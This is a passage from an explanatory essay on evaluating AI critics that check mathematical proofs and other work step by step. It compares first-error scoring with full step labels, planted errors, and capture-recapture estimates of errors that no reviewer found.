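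You cannot even tell from an average score what share of first errors a critic found. Since *c* cannot exceed 1, the formula for F1 implies that *a* is at least F1 / (2 − F1). For Claude Sonnet 5, this minimum is 0.849 / 1.151, or 74%. From the score alone, it could have found anywhere from 74% to nearly all of the first errors.

A perfect score would remove that uncertainty, but not the one about later steps. In the example with 100 flawed solutions, a critic that named every first error and nothing else would have a recall between 17% (100/600) and 100% (100/100). If the critic could report more than one step, we still would not know whether it would find a second mistake, how many false alarms it would raise after the first error, or in how many solutions it would list every error.

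### Uses that need only one error

The score, like the label, is best suited to accepting or rejecting solutions in which every step must be right. A critic that identifies the first error also rejects the solution, so *a* is a lower limit on the share of flawed solutions it rejects. Developers who use a critic to filter solutions, or to choose the best of several, may not need to know anything else.

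Even then, the result may not carry over to harder problems. The small critic trained on PRM800K is less than two points behind Claude Sonnet 5 on ProcessBench. On IMO-GradingBench, where critics judge whether proofs for IMO-level problems are fully correct, its balanced accuracy is 57.0%, compared with 80.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 50% for random guessing. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the small critic to select the best of several proofs, it did little better than chance. The same base model trained on their own data selected better proofs, despite scoring only 74.9 on ProcessBench.

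A first-error index is also enough if the solver goes back to the last correct step and rewrites everything after it, since this discards any later mistakes.

Finding the first error is not enough for editing a solution. If a critic reports one error at a time, the pen-shop solution needs three rounds of repair, for steps 1, 5 and 7. Suppose the critic has an 80% chance of finding whichever error is now the earliest, and the process stops as soon as the critic accepts the solution. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three repairs happen is 0.8³, or 51%, so the critic would leave a mistake in almost half of such solutions.

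A referee's report also needs more than the first error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system that divides a referee's work between two AI agents. The first breaks a solution into parts and proposes possible errors, aiming to cover as many as it can. The second tries to remove false alarms by classifying each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial. Testing the first agent requires measuring its recall, and testing the second requires measuring its precision, but a first-error score measures neither for the steps after the first error.

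The gap is most serious when people rely on the critic to check work they could not easily check themselves, because they will tend to treat any step it doesn't list as sound. In the example with 100 solutions and one report in each, the critic reports no errors in the 500 later steps, and its score is the same whether none or all of them are wrong. If a critic reported only the sign slip in the proof about circles, a reader who trusted its list would correct the sign and accept a proof that does not establish its conclusion.

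## What critics find when every step is labelled

Experts labelled all 1,860 steps in *Hard2Verify*, so the benchmark can measure what a critic finds after the first error. *Hard2Verify* tests 29 critics on three tasks. In the first, the critic gives a verdict on every step. The second uses those verdicts to judge the whole solution, which is rejected if the critic marks any step wrong. The third is the ProcessBench task of naming the first wrong step.

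All three combine accuracy on correct items with accuracy on wrong items using the ProcessBench score, under the clearer name "balanced F1". The researchers treat a correct item as a positive, so they call the accuracy on wrong items the "true negative rate". For single steps, this rate is the share of the 780 wrong steps that the critic marks wrong, which is its recall of wrong steps under the strict rule.

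| Critic | Recall of wrong steps | Correct steps accepted | Balanced F1, steps | Balanced F1, whole solutions | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 94.4% | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 88.1% | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7% | 94.5% | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 97.5% | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 48.4% | 80.0% | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |
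| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22.1% | 89.5% | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 98.4% | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 found about 614 of the 780 wrong steps and wrongly flagged about 61 of the 1,080 correct ones, which gives a precision of 91%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar precision, 93%, but missed more than half of the wrong steps.

The table also shows that real critics rank differently depending on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro found far more wrong steps than gpt-oss-120B but did worse at naming the first error. Of the six PRMs, UniversalPRM-7B was the best at judging steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was the best at the other two tasks. The PRM results are less certain than the others. The researchers chose each PRM's cut-off score using 100 solutions from the benchmark itself, and the published percentages imply that they scored these two PRMs on only about half of the solutions.

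### Why weak critics pass nearly every step

A critic that guessed at random would get a balanced F1 of 50 on steps. Llama-3.3-70B got 18.4 because it accepted almost everything, including 90% of the wrong steps. The other weak language models failed the same way. Recall of wrong steps falls towards zero from the strongest critic to the weakest, while the share of correct steps accepted rises towards 100%.

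A critic can accept a step without understanding it, but it usually has to find a specific error to reject one. In one *Hard2Verify* solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left a case out of a proof by cases. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps. Neither step contains a visible slip, so a reader has to know what a full argument would need to notice the gap.

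If this explanation is right, models that are better at solving problems should reject more flawed solutions. The ranking in *Hard2Verify* roughly follows mathematical ability. Kong and colleagues had 11 model configurations write proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems and judge other models' proofs of the same problems. The rank correlation between skill at writing proofs and skill at rejecting flawed ones was 0.78. But Claude Opus 4.8 came third at writing proofs and only seventh at rejecting flawed ones, so a model that writes proofs well can still be a lenient critic.

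Some critics also seem biased towards accepting steps before they check anything. Zhou and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B accepted a wrong step, its written check tended to repeat the step's claim instead of recalculating it. In one case, it accepted a solution that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. After the researchers shifted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with rejection, it calculated the correct result, x + 59.

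Running such a critic several times and taking a majority vote helps little. FARE-20B, a model fine-tuned for evaluation, located 28.5% of the first errors in *Hard2Verify* with one run and 28.3% with a vote over eight. Shifting its activations raised the figure to 37.3%. More reasoning within a single run can also help. Raising gpt-oss-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its balanced F1 on steps from 59.7 to 70.9, but voting over as many as 16 low-effort runs made almost no difference.

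### Asking for every step to find the first

A researcher can use a language model to find the first error by asking for its index directly, or by asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first step marked wrong. *Hard2Verify* compares the two methods on 23 models. Asking for every step raised balanced F1 for 12 models and lowered it for 11, and the strongest models tended to gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6 and GPT-4.1 fell from 21.3 to 11.9.

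The researchers suggest that judging each step forces a model to look more closely, which helps if it is capable enough to benefit. Their own figures point to a different explanation for Gemini. The whole-solution task uses the same step verdicts, so its results can be combined with the first-error scores to recover the counts:

| Critic | Correct solutions accepted (of 42), index prompt | Correct solutions accepted, every-step prompt | First errors located (of 158), index prompt | First errors located, every-step prompt |
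|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 36 | 99 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 34 | 83 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 22 | 38 | 63 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 41 | 41 | 38 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 37 | 41 | 48 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39 | 41 | 19 | 10 |

Gemini located two fewer first errors with the every-step prompt, but its score rose because it stopped rejecting 12 correct solutions. One possible reason is that asking for the first incorrect step implies that there is one, which would lead some models to invent an error. All six critics in the table accepted more correct solutions when they had to judge every step. The weaker ones also accepted more flawed solutions, and their scores fell.

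A first-error score therefore depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the critic. With the every-step prompt, Gemini marked 79% of the wrong steps and rejected 143 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it flagged was the first wrong step in only 81 of them.

### Checking a proof one module at a time

A critic that reads a whole proof in one pass may lose track of what each step relies on. The method that Barkallah and colleagues published in May 2026, Pseudo-Formalization with block verification, divides the work into four stages:

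1. A language model rewrites the proof as self-contained modules, recording which other modules each one uses. The model must not repair anything, and a separate check compares each module with the original proof. If the check finds a discrepancy, the model tries again, up to three attempts in all.
2. The model checks each module on its own, assuming that the results it uses are correct. It has to confirm that those results apply, and it classifies any problem as a genuine gap, a harmless omission or an error that a small correction would fix.
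3. A "calibrator", which is the same model with a different prompt, compares the reported problems with the original solution. It discards any that the rewriting introduced, looks for errors that the module checks missed, and gives a verdict on every original step.
4. The whole process runs *k* times, and a step counts as wrong if any run marks it wrong.

The second stage applies the local-validity rule, so it can catch independent later errors such as the wrong sum in the pen-shop solution. The calibrator then converts the result to the strict rule, because it is prompted to mark any step that essentially depends on an earlier wrong one.

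The method's main measures all compare two sets. For a solution *x*, let Y(x) be the steps that the experts marked wrong and Ŷ(x) the steps that the critic marked wrong. Then, adding up over all the solutions:

Recall = Σ |Ŷ(x) ∩ Y(x)| / Σ |Y(x)|

Precision = Σ |Ŷ(x) ∩ Y(x)| / Σ |Ŷ(x)|

Coverage is the share of flawed solutions for which Y(x) ⊆ Ŷ(x), meaning the critic marked every wrong step. The number of false errors per proof is the average size of Ŷ(x) \ Y(x), the steps the critic marked and the experts did not. This last measure is needed because a critic that marked every step would have perfect recall and coverage, but on *Hard2Verify* it would have 5.4 false errors per proof.

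None of these measures works if Y(x) contains only the first error. For the pen-shop solution, Y(x) would be {1}. A critic that reported all three native errors would then be scored as having made two false reports, while one that reported only step 1 would get full marks for coverage.

### Results over eight runs

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on *Hard2Verify* with GPT-5.4 mini. As a baseline, they gave the same model the benchmark's every-step prompt. After eight runs, both the method and the baseline had found around 90% of the wrong steps. The method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. The paper describes the method's coverage both as about the same as the baseline's and as slightly higher.

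Pooling the runs accounts for much of the high recall. Suppose a critic has a 40% chance of noticing a wrong step in any one run. If the runs are independent, at least one of eight will catch it 98% of the time, while a majority vote would catch it only 17% of the time. But false alarms also accumulate, so a 5% chance of rejecting a correct step in one run becomes 34% over eight. Real runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gains and losses are both smaller in practice. Still, a recall of 90% is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms.

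High recall does not guarantee high coverage either. A critic that found 90% of the 780 wrong steps would miss 78. If each miss were in a different solution, the critic would have a complete list for only 80 of the 158 flawed solutions, or 51%. If all 78 were in the same eight solutions, coverage would be 95%. To judge whether to trust a critic's list as complete, a reader needs the coverage figure.

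The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. A critic that received the modules but judged the whole proof in one call still beat the baseline, so the rewriting helps by itself. The method did worse than the baseline without the calibrator's own judgment, when a model took the module reports as true and only matched them to the original steps. False alarms from the module checks probably explain part of the drop. The strict labels may explain another part, since the module checks would not be expected to report inherited errors.

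### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic that marks the right step may not have understood the mistake. It could have marked the step because it misread a definition there, and it would still be scored as correct on every measure above.

In their VerifierBench test, Kong and colleagues scored each critic's verdicts on whole proofs in two ways. The first score depended only on whether the critic accepted or rejected the proof. The second also depended on its reasons, using VerifierBench's credits of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 for rejecting a flawed proof. Across 11 model configurations, checking the reasons lowered the average true negative rate by 12.3 points and the average balanced F1 by 9.0.

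| Critic | True negative rate, verdict only | True negative rate, reasons checked | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, reasons checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

The true negative rate here refers to whole proofs, unlike the step-level rate in *Hard2Verify*. The second version gives half credit for rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reason, so it is not the share of flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the average credit per rejection, which is about 0.75 for GPT-5.5. This could mean that nearly all its rejections found the main error but were incomplete or included minor false alarms, or that half were fully right and half missed the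 main error. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.92, so it usually had good reasons when it rejected a proof, but it rejected few.

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs. In 74 of them it missed a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and in 25 a structural one, such as an incomplete argument. These errors may be the most common, so the counts do not show that they are the hardest to find. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

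Even the second score cannot give the critics' recall, since the experts did not have to label anything after the first fatal error.

### One mistake can count as nine wrong steps

*Hard2Verify* labels the later steps, but its recall figures count wrong steps, and one mistake can produce many of them. Suppose a proof has a false lemma in step 2 that eight later steps rely on, and a separate mistake in step 11 that nothing else uses. Under the strict rule, the proof has ten wrong steps. A critic that finds the false lemma and marks everything built on it has 90% recall, while a critic that finds only the mistake in step 11 has 10%, even though each has found one of the two mistakes.

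Recall under the strict rule therefore counts each mistake once, plus once more for every step that inherits it. Even a fatal mistake in the last step, like the missing existence argument in the proof about circles, counts only once.

The effect could be large. GPT-5 rejected 148 flawed solutions, and its first flag was in the right place in 107 of them, so it marked between 107 and 148 of the 158 first errors. The rest of the 614 wrong steps it found, between 466 and 507, were later ones, which is 75% to 82% of the 622 later wrong steps. If most of those steps are inherited, GPT-5's recall largely reflects an ability to follow the consequences of a mistake it had already found. The same recall is much more impressive if many of the steps contain mistakes of their own.

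No published analysis appears to split the 780 wrong steps into native and inherited errors. The closest thing is another experiment by Barkallah and colleagues, in which the critic was given the problem and one step at a time, without the surrounding solution, so it could not reject a step for relying on an earlier mistake. After four runs, it had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61, if the paper gives its unlabelled pair of figures in its usual order.

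The share of wrong steps that contain native errors could be below 61%, because a critic that sees the problem can sometimes tell that an inherited result is false. For example, a critic shown only the pen-shop problem and "140 × 2 = $280 revenue" could work out that the revenue should be $300. A critic may also reject a step because definitions the step relies on are missing. To separate native from inherited errors properly, someone would have to check whether each wrong step follows from what it uses.

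A small test on separate mistakes suggests that recall can be much lower when inherited errors don't add to the count. Barkallah and colleagues ran their method with GPT-5.5 on the 24 distinct errors from the First Proof referee reports, and counted an error as found only if the method's report matched both the passage and the referees' explanation. One run found 66% of the errors at 77% precision, while the baseline found 54% at almost the same precision. More runs raised the method's recall only to 71% and barely changed the baseline's. The way of counting errors is only one possible reason that recall was lower than the 90% on *Hard2Verify*, because the First Proof test uses a small number of research-level proofs.

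### Newer critics

The most recent step-level results on *Hard2Verify* come from August 2026, when Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested several newer models. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the benchmark's own prompt, almost the same as GPT-5's 85.8. With a prompt that the researchers wrote themselves, the scores were:

| Critic | Balanced F1, steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
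| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |

With the new prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost 14 points lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the original one. Gemini 3.1 Pro is unlikely to be a worse critic, and the change of prompt may be responsible. The new prompt asks for a list of specific defects and the steps each one refers to, rather than a verdict on every step. A step counts as marked wrong only if the critic names it.

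An example in the paper shows how this can lower recall. The third step of one solution is the false claim that all roots of the polynomial rᵏ + … + r − k except r = 1 have an absolute value below 1. For k = 2, the polynomial is (r − 1)(r + 2), which has a root at −2. The critic explains this correctly and adds that the rest of the case depends on the false claim, but it lists only step 3, so under the strict rule it gets no credit for the steps that inherit the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6's precision of 81.7% and recall of only 62.5% would fit this pattern, although it may simply have missed many mistakes.

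Wang and colleagues also combined several critics into a "jury". Each critic lists defects separately, and then either another model call merges the lists or the critics debate them. A jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored up to 12 points higher than the individual Claude and Gemini models, at 8% to 16% of the cost of Claude Opus 4.6. The gain came mostly from higher recall.

Other recent work measures only whether a critic rejects flawed solutions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another checks them. The researchers chose the rejection threshold that worked best on the test data while rejecting at most 5% of correct solutions. With gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify rejected 84.7% of flawed *Hard2Verify* solutions, against 69.2% for a vote over 16 ordinary judgments. Adding OSVerify's error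 check to block verification raised that method's rejection rate from 89.6% to 94.4%.

The paper also uses "coverage", but to mean the share of flawed solutions in which the first agent proposes at least one serious error. By that definition, a critic covers a solution with five mistakes when it finds any one of them, whereas Barkallah and colleagues would require it to find all five.

There seem to be no step-level scores yet for the models released in autumn 2026, but a case from Nie and colleagues suggests that those models still miss errors in research mathematics. OSVerify found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers had missed the mistake, and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had not caught it either.

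## Estimating recall when the list of errors is incomplete

Human reviewers missed the mistake in the Manin constant proof, so any error list they drew up would have omitted it. Someone scoring OSVerify against that list would have counted its correct report of the mistake as a false alarm. Any incomplete list can cause correct reports to be miscounted in this way.

For example, an expert might list the native errors in steps 1 and 7 of the pen-shop solution but overlook the wrong sum in step 5. Two critics then report two errors each, and all their reports are right:

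| Steps reported | Recall on the list | True recall | Precision on the list | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| 1, 7 | 2/2 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/2 |

The two critics did equally well, but the first critic's recall on the list is half the second's. Recall on the list is too low for the first critic and too high for the second, so no general correction would fix both.

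### Errors that authors disclosed

ArxivMathGradingBench, compiled by Barkallah and colleagues, lists 109 errors in 100 mathematics papers, and the list is incomplete by design. The team searched the revision comments on papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2023 and 2025 for words such as "error" and "flaw" alongside "lemma", "theorem" or "proposition". A language model removed comments about typos and formatting, and the team checked the rest by hand until they had 100 papers with a known error location. Critics receive the uncorrected version of each paper.

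Luck could determine whether an error reached the list. One comment credits a reader with pointing out a miscalculation in a lemma. Without that reader, the lemma might still count as correct.

The papers have no numbered steps, so a critic lists the location of each problem and describes it. GPT-5.4 mini then compares each location with the one the author gave. A location matches if it is the same result or a passage in that result's statement or proof. Critics get no credit for naming a different result that relies on the faulty one, although they would get credit for such inherited errors on *Hard2Verify*.

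Even after eight runs, block verification and the single-prompt baseline each missed roughly 40% of the listed errors, although block verification had higher recall. It also had better coverage, meaning that it found every listed error in more of the papers. Barkallah and colleagues plot coverage without giving a figure, but its approximate range can be calculated from the counts. Forty percent of the 109 errors is about 44. Because there are only nine more errors than papers, those 44 misses must fall in 35 to 44 of the 100 papers, so coverage is between about 56% and 65%.

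Both critics also made several reports per paper that matched nothing on the list. Each of these is either a false alarm or a real error that the author did not disclose. Five unmatched reports on a paper could therefore include anywhere from zero to five false alarms, so the measured precision is a lower limit.

These limits hold only if the matches are right. Suppose the author's comment mentions Theorem 1, whose proof contains Propositions 1.1 and 1.2, and the mistake is in 1.2. A critic that wrongly objects to 1.1 still gets a match because 1.1 is part of the theorem's proof, and that false alarm raises both recall and precision. Barkallah and colleagues also tried a stricter rule on 35 of the papers, accepting only reports that named the listed result itself. Block verification's lead over the baseline grew under this rule, so loose matching does not seem to explain its advantage.

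### Errors that referees reported

The same researchers' second benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, covers 16 proofs, three of them correct, and uses the 24 errors from their First Proof referee reports. The entry for each error quotes the faulty passage and explains what is wrong. GPT-5.5 decides whether a critic's report identifies the same defect, such as a missing condition or misused theorem.

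The researchers checked eight reports that the judge had accepted as matches and disagreed with the judge on two. If a quarter of all matches were wrong, block verification's single-run recall would fall from 66%, or about 16 errors, to about 50%. Eight cases are too few to support that correction, and the check did not cover correct matches that the judge rejected. But with only 24 errors, each wrong match can change recall by about four percentage points.

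Coverage is also much less certain here than for the arXiv papers, because several errors can be in the same proof. The critic's list of errors would be complete for only 5 of the 13 flawed proofs if the eight missed errors were in eight different proofs, but for 12 if they were all in one.

Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list as complete, so they count every unmatched report as a false alarm. That assumption is doubtful, because the referees were grading the proofs and did not need to find every flaw. The unmatched reports, about 23% of the critic's total, may include real errors that no referee mentioned. It is therefore safer to read the measured precision of 77% as another lower limit, again assuming the matches are right.

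### Planting errors

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by inserting errors themselves. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of AI peer review, did this with scientific manuscripts. In one example, the abstract and the results both reported a 2.25× speed-up, and the researchers changed the figure in the abstract to 2.5×. Because they know which errors they planted, they can calculate the share that a reviewer finds.

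In 2024, OpenAI used planted errors to develop CriticGPT, a critic for code. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. PRMBench (Song and colleagues, 2025) uses planted errors in mathematical reasoning and sorts them into nine types.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, extended those error types to 14 for medical reasoning. They started with correct solutions to 6,500 medical questions. For each solution, they chose one to three error types and told a language model which step to corrupt and how, such as by removing a safety check or inventing a test result. A program compared the texts to confirm which steps had changed, and physicians reviewed the results. The corrupted solutions have 9.6 steps on average, of which 3.3 are wrong. In one, step 5 contains an invented blood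 test result and steps 8 and 9 rely on it, but the diagnosis is still correct.

Planting errors lets researchers measure recall separately for each type, which can reveal weaknesses that an overall score hides. The overall score here averages the F1 for wrong steps and the F1 for correct ones. A PRM that the researchers trained on similar data scored highest, at 86.6%, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4, the best of 20 prompted critics. But the PRM still missed nearly half of the errors in which a necessary earlier step was absent, and about a third of the missing safety checks.

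Knowing where an error was planted is not enough to tell which later steps are wrong. Physicians who independently labelled 5,763 steps from corrupted solutions agreed on 84.7% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. The labelling rule still matters, and so does the quality of the original text, because a critic that finds a mistake already in that text will appear to have raised a false alarm.

A planted change may not be an error. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) plant errors in laboratory protocols and point out that a protocol can differ from the reference and still be valid. Their labels cover only the "designated" violations. On their test set, the small model they trained had 70% recall and 85% precision, while GPT-6-luna had 57% recall and 41% precision. The small model may be partly better at finding errors, but it trained on errors made in the same way as those in the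 test, so it may also have learned to recognize the researchers' alterations.

### Why planted errors may be easier to find

The main objection to planted errors is that critics may find them more easily than natural ones. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two in the dataset they built for PARC. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying steps when it saw the whole solution so far:

| Source of the problems | Solutions with natural errors | Solutions with planted errors |
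|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.8% | 75.3% |
| MATH | 50.9% | 68.4% |
| Orca-Math | 59.6% | 65.8% |
| MetaMathQA | 56.3% | 71.7% |

GPT-4o had planted the errors itself, which might have helped it recognise them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar gap on GSM8K, with 58.4% on natural errors and 77.0% on planted ones. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that tests with planted errors can make models look better at finding real mistakes than they are.

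The size of the gap is harder to interpret because these accuracies include correct steps. On the natural GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o's accuracy was about 96% for correct steps, 48% for native errors and 13% for inherited errors. At those rates, its overall accuracy would be 75.3% on a set of solutions in which 68% of the steps were correct, 17% had native errors and 15% had inherited errors. Some of the gap could therefore come from a higher share of correct steps in the planted solutions.

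Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) credits Mills with proposing in 1972 to plant defects in a program and use them to estimate the number of real ones. If testers find 8 of 10 planted defects and 12 real ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, then the testers have found 80% of the real defects, and there are 15 real defects in total. Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that planted defects are much easier to find, which would make Mills's estimate too low and the testers' apparent recall too high. If the testers in this example had found only half of the real defects, there would be 24.

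### Pooling reports from several critics

Researchers can also extend an incomplete list by pooling reports from several critics. They remove duplicates and ask experts to judge every report that doesn't match an error on the list. They then add the confirmed errors to the list and score all the critics again.

Experts are likely to confirm some of these reports. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one that the company's internal models had overlooked. They also report errors in published papers, which the original authors later confirmed. On a benchmark like ArxivMathGradingBench, such reports would count against the critic.

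Most of the work is in the expert judgments. Running block verification eight times on all 100 arXiv papers cost $772, or about a dollar per paper for each run. Judging a single report on a research paper could take an expert far longer than reading a step of a competition proof. Experts can reduce this work by judging a random sample of the reports. If they judge 50 of 400 unmatched reports and find that 10 are real, about 80 of the 400 probably are, and that estimate is enough to improve the estimate of precision.

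A model could also screen the reports before the experts see them. Nie and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b was better at judging whether one proposed error was serious than at judging a whole solution. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.90 for single proposed errors and 0.68 for whole solutions. But a screening model will discard some real errors, which the experts will then never see.

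Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, analysed a pool of this kind from one software team. Two to four language models independently reviewed each of 18 pieces of work, mostly code, and a person reconciled their reports into a list of 154 confirmed issues:

| Number of models that found the issue | Issues |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 43 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 |

GPT-5.5 found 59.5% of the confirmed issues in the work it reviewed, and no model exceeded about 64%. A list based on any one model's review would have missed more than a third of the issues. The confirmation process was not fully independent, because a Claude model helped draft the lists and other Claude models were among the reviewers.

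Even the pooled list omits issues that every model missed, so Stone treats the recall figures as upper limits. Stone calculates that models from one provider find an average of 33.6% of the 154 issues, models from two providers 57.1%, and models from all five 100%. The 100% figure is almost true by definition, because the pool consists mainly of what those models found. The 33.6% figure counts issues as missed even if they were in work that the provider's models never reviewed, so the figures exaggerate the benefit of adding a second provider.

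### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The overlap between reviewers' lists can help estimate how many errors they all missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a text, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 errors. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, or 60%. If 60% is also the first reviewer's recall for the whole text, the text contains 12 / 0.6 = 20 errors, and both reviewers missed 4 of them.

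In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* errors with *c* in common, the estimated total is

N = ab / c

If the first reviewer finds each of the *N* errors with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, independently of each other, they should find about *pN* and *qN* errors, with about *pqN* in common. The product of the first two numbers divided by the third is *N*.

This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and check how many in a second catch have marks. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen's 1896 estimate of fish migrating into a Danish fjord and Lincoln's independent 1930 work on waterfowl. According to Klazar's *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025), the mathematician George Pólya suggested the formula for proofreaders in 1975.

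Briand and colleagues describe a 1973 proposal by Basin to apply capture-recapture to software, treating the defects one tester found as the marked animals and those a second tester found as the second catch. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, give 1992 as the year the method was introduced to software inspections, in which people read a document or program to find faults. In an early study, Eick and colleagues had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors said they did, but this is weak evidence, because inspectors who all miss the same defects have no reason to suspect that those defects exist.

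The method depends on several assumptions. Both reviewers must examine the same text, and every error they report must be real. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016), which uses a related method to estimate how many faulty records remain in a database, explicitly makes the second assumption, that workers can overlook a faulty record but never mark a good one as faulty. Someone must also recognise when two reports describe the same error. Finally, each reviewer must be just as likely to find an error the other found as one the other missed.

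The table shows what happens to the example when an assumption fails:

| Situation | Reports (first, second, shared) | Estimated total | True total | First reviewer's estimated recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 12, 10, 6 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 60% |
| Each reviewer adds three different false alarms | 15, 13, 6 | 32.5 | 20 | 46% | 60% |
| Nobody notices that two pairs of reports are duplicates | 12, 10, 4 | 30 | 20 | 40% | 60% |
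| Neither reviewer can see ten further errors | 12, 10, 6 | 20 | 30 | 60% | 40% |

False alarms and unrecognised duplicates can make a critic's recall look too low, but experts can reduce both by checking the reports. They cannot detect a shared blind spot this way, because it produces the same counts as when all the assumptions hold.

Reviewers do not have to miss exactly the same errors for this to happen. It is enough that some errors are harder than others for both of them. Imagine a text with ten easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer finds about 9 + 1 = 10 errors. They share about 8.1 easy ones and 0.1 hard ones, so the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12 instead of 20. Each reviewer's recall appears to be 82% when it is really 50%. More generally, if both reviewers have a chance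 pᵢ of finding error *i*, the estimate tends towards

(Σpᵢ)² / Σpᵢ²

The estimated total equals the true total only if every error is equally easy to find. Otherwise it is too low. But when reviewers specialise, for example if one checks calculations and the other checks logic, their lists overlap little and the estimate is too high.

### How well the estimates work

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects from its own development, which experimenters had put back in. Six to eight people inspected each document. The researchers made estimates from every possible group of inspectors of a given size, so they could compare many estimates with the known total.

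The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. The researchers recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it takes the number of defects found by exactly one of *k* inspectors, multiplies it by (k − 1)/k, and adds the result to the number of distinct defects found.

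Stone's counts allow a rough estimate for language models. Of the 154 issues, 87 came from only one model, and two to four models reviewed each piece of work. The formula adds 44 issues if *k* is 2 and 65 if *k* is 4, for a total of about 198 to 219. A model that found 60% of the confirmed issues would have found 42% to 47% of all issues. The true share may be lower, because the groups of reviewers are small and the models may miss the same issues.

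Repeated runs of one model are a particularly poor substitute for separate reviewers. The baseline found about 13 of the 24 errors on FirstProofGradingBench, and further runs added almost nothing. If two runs find the same 13 errors, capture-recapture estimates a total of 13 × 13 / 13 = 13 errors and a recall of 100%. Models from different companies should do better, and Stone's models usually shared only about a third of their combined findings. But models from different companies can still miss the same error, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro both did with the mistake in the Manin constant proof.

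Chance can also shift the estimate considerably when the numbers are small. In the example with 12 and 10 errors, an overlap of 5 instead of 6 would raise the estimate from 20 to 24, and an overlap of 7 would lower it to about 17. With no overlap, the formula gives no estimate. Webster and Kemp calculated the exact distribution for this problem and found that two widely used formulas, including this one, can be substantially wrong in published applications.

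Researchers could measure the bias for a particular pair of critics on a fully labelled benchmark such as *Hard2Verify*. They would estimate the number of wrong steps from the critics' overlap and compare it with the 780 that experts marked. Using the result to correct estimates on other material would be riskier. Briand and colleagues tried to adjust their estimates using errors from earlier inspections, but found theoretical limits to the approach, which their data confirmed.

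## What first-error labels do to critics trained on them

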